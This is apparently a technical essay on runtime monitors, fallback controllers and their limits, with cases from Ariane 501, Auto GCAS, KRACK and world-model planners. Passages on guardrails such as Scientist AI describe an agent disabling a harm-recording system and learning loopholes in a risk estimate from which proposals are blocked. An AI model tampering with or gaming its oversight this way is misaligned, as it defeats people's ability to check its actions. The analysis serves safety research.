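A check that runs ten times a second with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 raises 36 false alarms an hour on average. If the model fails once every 1,000 hours, there are 36,000 false alarms for every real failure. Reducing this to one false alarm every 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm probability of about 3 in 100 million per check.

A *persistence rule* raises the alarm only after several positive checks in a row. If each check has a 0.001 chance of a false positive, independent of the others, the probability of three in a row is one in a billion, which is about one false alarm in 28,000 hours. But false positives tend to last. Suppose glare causes them, and each one has a 90% chance of continuing at the next check. The same overall rate then produces 3.6 episodes an hour, and 81% of them last at least three checks, so the vehicle still gets about three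 false alarms an hour.

Requiring several positives in a row also delays real alarms. If a single check detects a fault half the time, three positives in a row take 14 checks on average, or 1.4 seconds at ten checks per second. A vehicle at 20 m/s covers 28 metres in that time. The betting tests accumulate evidence instead of requiring a fixed count, and they have a proven limit on false alarms, but they also take time to detect a fault.

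The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, stopping is worthwhile whenever it would avert a collision risk above 1 in 10,000, so the vehicle should stop as soon as its confidence in safety drops below 0.9999. A monitor with a calibration error of 0.1 is too imprecise to apply this threshold.

One way to handle this is to begin with mild responses. At a confidence of 0.95, the vehicle might slow down and test its brakes, which does little harm if the alarm is false and produces better evidence if it is real. It would stop only if the evidence of a problem grew stronger.

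### What a fallback can guarantee

In the *Simplex* architecture, a trusted controller backs up a complex one, and the system has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep it safe. If the trusted controller needs 40 metres to stop a car, switching 30 metres from an obstacle is too late.

Mitsch and Platzer define a fallback as any program whose decisions the verified model permits, and they prove two *recoverability theorems* for such fallbacks.

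Suppose the invariant holds and the controller proposes an action that its monitor rejects. If the fallback replaces the action before it takes effect, and the physics then follows the model, the invariant still holds afterwards, because the safety proof covers any permitted decision followed by modelled physics.

Suppose the physics matched the model in the last step but doesn't in the current one. The invariant would still hold if the fallback had acted at the start of the current step and the physics had followed the model from then on.

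The theorem about wrong physics is much weaker than it first sounds. The monitor detects the deviation only from its effects at the end of the step, when it is too late for the fallback. The theorem also assumes that the physics follows the model, which the alarm has just contradicted. Mitsch and Platzer state this limit when they describe such violations as recoverable in the model.

In the water tank example, the tank holds 100 litres, and the alarm went off at 99.5 because a faulty valve was letting in 0.2 litres per second more than the controller had chosen. The model still permits an inflow of 0.25 litres per second for the next 2 seconds. If the fallback chose that inflow, the valve would actually let in 0.45 litres per second and the tank would overflow. Draining at the full rate of 1 litre per second would prevent the overflow, even with the faulty valve. The model permits both responses,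 so the engineer needs a reason from outside the model to prefer draining.

### A correct alarm on ice

Suppose the proof assumes braking of 6 m/s². A car at 20 m/s then needs about 33 metres to stop. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres. If the car first brakes 33 metres before an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s even if the monitor raises a correct alarm within a tenth of a second.

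Steering away may not work either, because it depends on the same grip. If the tyres can provide only 2 m/s² in any direction, moving 3 metres sideways takes 1.7 seconds, in which the car travels 35 metres. The fallback would have worked on the dry road, where the car didn't need it, because at 6 m/s² the same manoeuvre takes 1 second and 20 metres.

For an alarm to be useful here, the distance remaining when it goes off must be at least

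v × (delay) + v²/(2b),

where b is the braking that the road really allows. With half a second for detection and switching, that is 10 + 100 = 110 metres. The car would have to test its brakes before that point, or drive slowly enough for the worst road it might meet. To stop within 33 metres on this ice, it could travel at no more than 11.5 m/s.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a runtime check had detected a broken assumption, and the programmed response caused the breakup.

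Ariane 5 had two units that measured its orientation and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software came largely from Ariane 4. Part of it converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that might not fit. They protected four, but not this one, because they believed it would stay within its limits. But horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5's trajectory than on Ariane 4's.

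About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the number became too large and the computer raised an error. The specification required it to respond to any error by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting the processor down. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that didn't exist, and the rocket broke apart.

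The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down one unit and use the other. Switching units doesn't help when both run the same faulty software on the same trajectory. The Inquiry Board noted that the response had shut down two healthy units.

The alarm also concerned a calculation that aligned the unit before lift-off and had no purpose during flight. In CoCo's terms, the assumption was not relevant to safety, and the vehicle would have been fine if it had ignored the error. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) accordingly lists "no processor shutdown" among the agency's corrective measures.

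### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide a more successful example. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high acceleration. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot then gets control back.

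Earlier systems only gave warnings, which are no help to an unconscious pilot. They also gave too many, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design principles for Auto GCAS, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off and lose its protection.

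Test pilots helped decide when the system should act by flying towards terrain and pulling up when they reached their limit of comfort. This gave the earliest moment an automatic recovery could start without annoying them. The latest moment is when a maximum-performance recovery would just clear the ground. The developers call the time between the two the *nuisance budget*, and any error in the prediction has to fit within it. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn the pilots' trust.

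A car on ice may have no nuisance budget. Suppose drivers at 20 m/s accept automatic braking only within 60 metres of an obstacle. On the dry road, the car must start braking at least 33 metres away to stop in time, so the budget is 27 metres, or 1.3 seconds. On ice it must start braking at least 100 metres away, which is 40 metres before drivers would accept it.

The designers intended Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident seen in the past. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in operation since September 2014. The US Navy is about to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

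Unlike most AI systems, Auto GCAS guards against a single, well-defined harm, and its response, pulling up, is nearly always safe. But it has its own world model, since it relies on GPS and the terrain map, as AFRL explains. It also needs a correct reading of which way up the aircraft is. If it can't verify that reading, it disables itself, because a wrong one could make it steer the aircraft into the ground. The FAA VAIL project gives this as an example of doing no harm. Disabling itself is the right choice when the pilot is alert, but it leaves an unconscious pilot without protection.

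### When the fallback is a refusal

A system that gives advice or filters another system's actions seems to have an easier fallback, because it can refuse. For example, a guardrail like Scientist AI can block an action or withhold a prediction without having to control anything itself. This resembles the theorem about bad control decisions, in which a bad decision is replaced before it takes effect.

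But refusing an action is safe only if it is safe not to take it. If the guardrail sits between a planner and the brakes, blocking a command to brake leaves the car moving. Ariane's units did something similar when they stopped sending flight data, and the rest of the rocket could not continue safely without them.

Suppose a medical adviser estimates that a treatment has a 2% risk of serious harm and that leaving the patient untreated has a 10% risk. A guardrail that blocks every action with a risk above 1% would block the treatment and leave the patient with five times the risk. The 2026 version of Scientist AI avoids this mistake by comparing the odds of harm with and without the action. However, an alarm about the world model puts both estimates in doubt.

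The designers must therefore choose a fallback for each kind of decision in advance, and justify it without relying on the model that may have failed. The medical adviser, for example, might pass the case to a doctor with the data and a warning that the estimate is unreliable. This follows the Inquiry Board's advice to keep sending the best available data. Marking the data as doubtful also avoids the confusion between diagnostics and measurements. This fallback works only if a doctor is available in time and has kept enough practice to decide without the adviser.

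Frequent refusals also create risks. A filter that checks 10,000 harmless requests a day with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 refuses about ten of them. If those ten include urgent cases, some people will come to harm, and others may move to a system without a filter, much as pilots switched off their warnings.

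## Failures that neither kind of check can see

Some model failures cause harm without first triggering an alarm, even when every monitor works as designed. A fallback that relies on an alarm can't prevent that harm.

### Harm too rare to test

Suppose a model claims that each action causes harm with a probability of one in a million, but the true probability is one in ten thousand. The best-placed opponent of this model is a bettor who knows the true rate. Each harm multiplies her wealth by 100, and each harmless action multiplies it by about 0.9999. The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows on average by

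D = 0.0001 × ln 100 + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.000362

per action. At a false-alarm level of 0.001 she needs about 6.91/0.000362 ≈ 19,100 actions, by which time she can expect about two harms.

Her wealth rises only when harm occurs, because every harmless action is slight evidence for the lower rate. One harm raises her wealth to at most 100, so her alarm can't go off before the second harm. In a third of cases, the second harm comes after more than about 23,000 actions, and she then has to wait for at least one more harm.

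The posterior shifts just as slowly, because the log odds of the true theory over the false one also grow by D per action on average. If the prior makes the true rate 1,000 times less probable than the claimed one, the two theories reach even odds after about 19,100 actions.

An operator could instead treat the first harm as an alarm. People will investigate a serious accident whatever the statistics are. But that alarm also comes too late for whoever was harmed.

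A proof usually assumes that some event never happens. A single occurrence refutes the assumption, but the monitor can't detect the error until the event happens. For example, a proof might assume that pedestrians never step into the road. If one steps out 100 metres ahead, the car can still stop after the monitor detects the violation, but at 10 metres the detection comes too late.

For both kinds of check, the remedy is to monitor something more common than the harm. Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as harms, both in reality and according to the model. The model predicts one near miss in 10,000 actions, and the true rate is one in 100. The same bettor now needs about 190 actions, and the chance of a harm during them is only about 2%. This works only if the model is right about how near misses relate to harms, which is a further assumption.

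### Models that differ only on an untried action

Suppose drivers can switch on a traction mode, and did so on half the journeys in a large log. The cars skidded on 2% of journeys with the mode on and 10% with it off. An engineer wants the software to switch the mode on for every journey, which nobody has tried.

Two models explain the log. In the causal model, the mode prevents skids. In the selection model, the mode has no effect on skids, but half the roads are wet and drivers use the mode only on dry ones.

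| | Causal model | Selection model |
|---|---|---|
| Skids when drivers switch the mode on | 2% | 2% |
| Skids when drivers leave it off | 10% | 10% |
| Skids if the software always switches it on | 2% | 6% |

This is called *non-identifiability*, which means that no amount of this data can determine which model is right. Both models give every possible log the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes their odds. If the prior gives the causal model 90%, the predicted risk of the new plan stays at 2.4% however many journeys are logged. Predictive checks pass for both models, and a bettor who backs one against the other never gains or loses money. A guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory would report 6%, but only if someone had thought of the selection model.

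A proof that assumes the mode works on every road has the same problem. Its monitor checks only the steps that occur, and every step in the log fits the assumption. The first step that doesn't fit comes when the software switches the mode on and the car skids on a wet road.

The engineer could tell the two models apart by having the software switch the mode on for randomly chosen journeys, whatever the driver would have done. If the selection model is right, about 260 such journeys would multiply the odds in its favour by 1,000. They would also include about 15 skids, so the engineer should run them slowly or on a test track. Recording the state of the road would be easier and would show that the log contains no wet journeys with the mode on, but it wouldn't settle which model is right.

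In one version of this problem, new data can move the posterior away from the theory the designers want. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that the label "harm" appears when harm has occurred with the theory that it appears when the recording system reports harm. While the system works, both theories predict the same data and keep their prior odds. Now suppose an agent disables the system and a harm goes unrecorded. The second theory predicted the missing label and the first, which the designers want, did not, so the posterior shifts toward the second.

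Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the guardrail's cautious set. If tampering is also harmful under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This requires a low threshold for keeping theories, which also makes the guardrail overcautious.

A world model can predict perfectly and still not determine which plan is best. Many planners compress images into lists of numbers and choose the plan whose predicted list is closest to the goal's. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that two equally exact models can differ on which of two goals is closer. They also tested planners in two rooms joined by a door, where reaching a point just across the wall may take a long detour. On the longer task, one standard planner succeeded 13% of the time when it measured distance and 73% when it used a learned estimate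 of the remaining steps. More accurate predictions would not have revealed that distance was the wrong measure.

### Variables missing from the model

If the verified model of a car contains only its speed and its distance to the obstacle ahead, a cyclist approaching from the side changes neither, so the model monitor accepts every step.

A predictive check is more likely to detect a missing variable that affects something the model includes. For example, hot brakes would make successive braking rates similar, and a diagnostic for correlation over time could detect that. The same diagnostic would miss the cyclist, who leaves no pattern in the braking log.

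The security proofs for WPA2, a protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks, had a gap of this kind. A device joining a network first carries out a *handshake* with the access point to agree on a fresh key, then encrypts its data with that key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes what researchers had proved about both steps. A 2005 analysis concluded that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is highly secure as long as its *nonces*, numbers meant for a single use, never repeat.

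In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens' *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key already in use, which reset its nonces. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* calls the result a total loss of the privacy that WPA2 was supposed to provide. Yet the theorem about the handshake was still true, because the attack didn't depend on learning the key. The theorems about encryption were also true, but their condition no longer held. Nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together.

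A monitor derived from a model of key secrecy alone would have raised no alarm, because it would have had no variable for the nonces. A risk estimate based on past attacks would also have been low, since the handshake had gone 14 years without one.

But the condition that failed was written down in the encryption proofs, and a device can check it in one step by refusing to reuse a nonce with the same key. Engineers who combine several proofs should check each proof's assumptions against the conclusions of the others, and monitor any assumption that no other proof supports.

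*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to reveal these attacks. The model covers the handshakes, a sleep mode, data encryption and how these interact. The paper uses it to argue that the patched protocol meets its claimed guarantees. This is a much stronger result than the separate proofs, but it came three years after the attack had shown which details mattered.

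### Errors that the monitor shares with the model

A monitor can also check the right variable but get its value from a faulty sensor. Suppose a car's distance sensor always reads 5 metres too far. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and starts to brake when the sensor shows 40 metres, so the true distance is 35 metres. If it brakes at exactly 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

No reading contradicts the model before the impact. The speed falls at the right rate, and so does the measured distance, because a constant offset doesn't affect how fast the distance changes. At the moment of impact the sensor shows 5 metres, which is exactly enough to stop from 7 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer's allowance for sensor error doesn't help if the assumed bound is too small, because the safety proof and the monitor both use that bound. A slow drift that the monitor tolerates can produce the same kind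 of offset.

The Bayesian estimate is no better protected. If the engineer fits it to some of this sensor's readings and checks it against others, both sets contain the offset and the check passes.

Extra monitors add little if they share a weakness, as with the camera and radar that missed the same obstacles. If two monitors each miss 10% of model failures, and half of each monitor's misses come from a camera that both use, about 5.3% of failures get past both monitors, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

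In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), Jia, Liu and colleagues measured one kind of shared error in planners that use learned world models. The planners scored each action sequence by the distance between its predicted result and a picture of the goal. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot tasks, the researchers computed this score twice for each plan, once from the image the simulator actually reached and once from the model's prediction of that image. The score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from the simulator's image, but 0.54, close to guessing, when computed from the prediction.

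The scoring rule was the same both times, so the loss comes from the predictions. A monitor that receives only the model's predictions would have the same weakness, however good its rule for recognising failure. To avoid this, it needs a separate source of information, such as a second type of sensor or a reference measurement.

### Planners that find the model's errors

The model errors discussed so far do not depend on how the planner chooses actions. A planner that searches for actions the model rates as safe is more likely to choose actions whose danger the model underestimates.

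Suppose 100 plans each have a true risk of 3%, and the model's risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The estimates are right on average, so a check on randomly chosen plans would find no bias. But the lowest of the 100 estimates is about 0.5% on average. A guardrail that only approves plans with an estimated risk below 1% would approve a randomly chosen plan about 2% of the time, but at least one of the 100 would pass about 90% of the time. With 1,000 plans, a planner would almost certainly find one that passes.

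This effect is called the *optimiser's curse*. Jia and colleagues calculate that if the candidates are about equally good, the chosen one looks better than it is by roughly σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of candidates. For the 9,000 candidates their planner evaluates, this is about 4.3σ.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found the effect in publicly released world models. Their main planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. They ran the plan in a simulator after every round. In a task where an agent has to get past a wall, the predicted results kept improving, but the plans succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

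In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so longer planning doesn't always cause this failure.

Scores computed from the model's predictions, including those from detectors of unfamiliar inputs, barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.63 on two tasks. The detectors had little to detect because almost all the failed plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real images were. Restricting actions to the range seen in training helped on the wall task but not when a robot arm had to move a cube. In the cube task, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

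Tian and colleagues repaired the planner with what they call a round-trip check. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers what movement would lead from one to the other. If that differs from the planned movement, the plan gets a penalty. Success on the wall task rose from 39% to 76%, and the check added at most 3.1% to planning time in their tests. However, the planner now also searches for plans that pass the check, so a longer search might find new errors.

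On new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 most relevant recorded demonstrations and executed the result, instead of letting the model choose among them. This solved 127 of 168 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose. But in other environments, most failures happened because the search never tried a good plan that the model would have preferred. More search can help in those cases, so an engineer should find out what is causing the failures before limiting the search.

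*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a third remedy, which is to retrain the model on the situations that its planner creates. Ordinary held-out data are a poor substitute for these situations. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that optimisation concentrates on errors that are rare in the data, so a model can have a low average error and still lead to bad plans.

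*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies, or rules for choosing actions, in the opposite order from their real values. The paper proves that if the available policies can vary continuously in every direction and there are finitely many states and actions, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value.

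A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also derives a planning horizon within which large ones can't occur. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's probability and the real probability of any set of next states, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. If the horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps, one policy can't beat another by more than ε in the model and lose to it by more than ε in reality. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 steps, or one second for a vehicle that takes ten steps a second. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many planners will do well over longer horizons.

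A proof covers every action that the model permits, so if the model is right, no amount of search by a planner will find a dangerous permitted action. But a planner that minimises journey time will use the whole safety margin and start braking 40 metres from the obstacle every time. If the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the car hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. A cautious driver who starts braking at 60 metres would stop safely with the same brakes. The planner's search therefore turns a small error in an assumption into a collision, and the model monitor detects the weak brakes only once the car is too close to stop.

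Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem for their guardrail, which is how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. If the agent learns from which proposals the guardrail blocks, it could get better at finding these loopholes.

### The limit on universal tests

One might hope to cover the remaining failures with a single test that detects any departure from the model. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that no such test can have good power in all directions. Here a direction is a way of departing from the model, and orthogonal directions are departures with nothing in common. For any test with false-alarm probability a, and any set of orthogonal departures of size K,

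sum of (power − a)² over all the departures ≤ a(1 − a)(exp(K²) − 1).

The right side depends on neither the test nor the number of departures. For a = 0.05 and K = 2, it is about 2.55. A test designed for one particular departure of that size would detect it 64% of the time. Each departure that a test detects with 50% power adds (0.50 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.20 to the sum, so no test can have 50% power against more than 12 of these departures. There are infinitely many of them, and the test detects nearly all of them hardly more often than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time would.

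More data makes any particular departure easier to detect. But K measures a departure's size relative to the amount of data, so the same limit then applies to smaller departures.

Janssen doesn't consider the result surprising, and he advises learning which departures a test detects best. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for instance, compares two whole distributions but is most sensitive to a shift in the median. An engineer who applied it to braking rates would be more likely to notice that typical stops had become weaker than to notice a few very weak ones. Adaptive tests, whose focus depends on the data, have the same limitation. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, finds that none of them is best overall.

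*Tailor-Made Tests for Goodness of Fit to Semiparametric Hypotheses* (Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, 2006) therefore proposes tests that have some power to detect departures from the model in every direction, but concentrate it on the departures that matter most. For safety, these are the ones that could cause harm, and they may contribute very little to overall error. In an experiment from *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise in a single variable gave an agent a false belief about which of its goals was active. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, and the model's total prediction error did not indicate which episodes those would be.

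The table lists the failures with the earliest signal that each kind of assurance can give.

| Failure | Bayesian signal | Proof-side signal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is rarer than the data can test | Usually none until two or more harms | First occurrence of the "impossible" event, which may be the harm | Monitor near misses and other common precursors |
| Models differ only on an untried action | None; the odds stay at their prior values | None until someone takes the action | Randomised trials in safe conditions |
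| The model omits a variable | Unexplained patterns, if the variable affects recorded data | None unless it causes a step that the model forbids | A wider model; check one proof's assumptions against the others' conclusions |
| Monitor and model share an error | None if the held-out data contain the same error | None if the readings remain consistent with one another | An independent sensor or reference measurement |
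| A planner exploits the model's errors | Predictions keep improving while real results get worse | A forbidden step, often after the safety margin is gone | Execute plans in a trusted simulator; limit the search; retrain on the planner's own data |
| The departure lies where the test has little power | Alarms hardly more often than by chance | Does not apply to exact checks; statistical monitors have the same limit | Choose tests for the departures that could cause harm |
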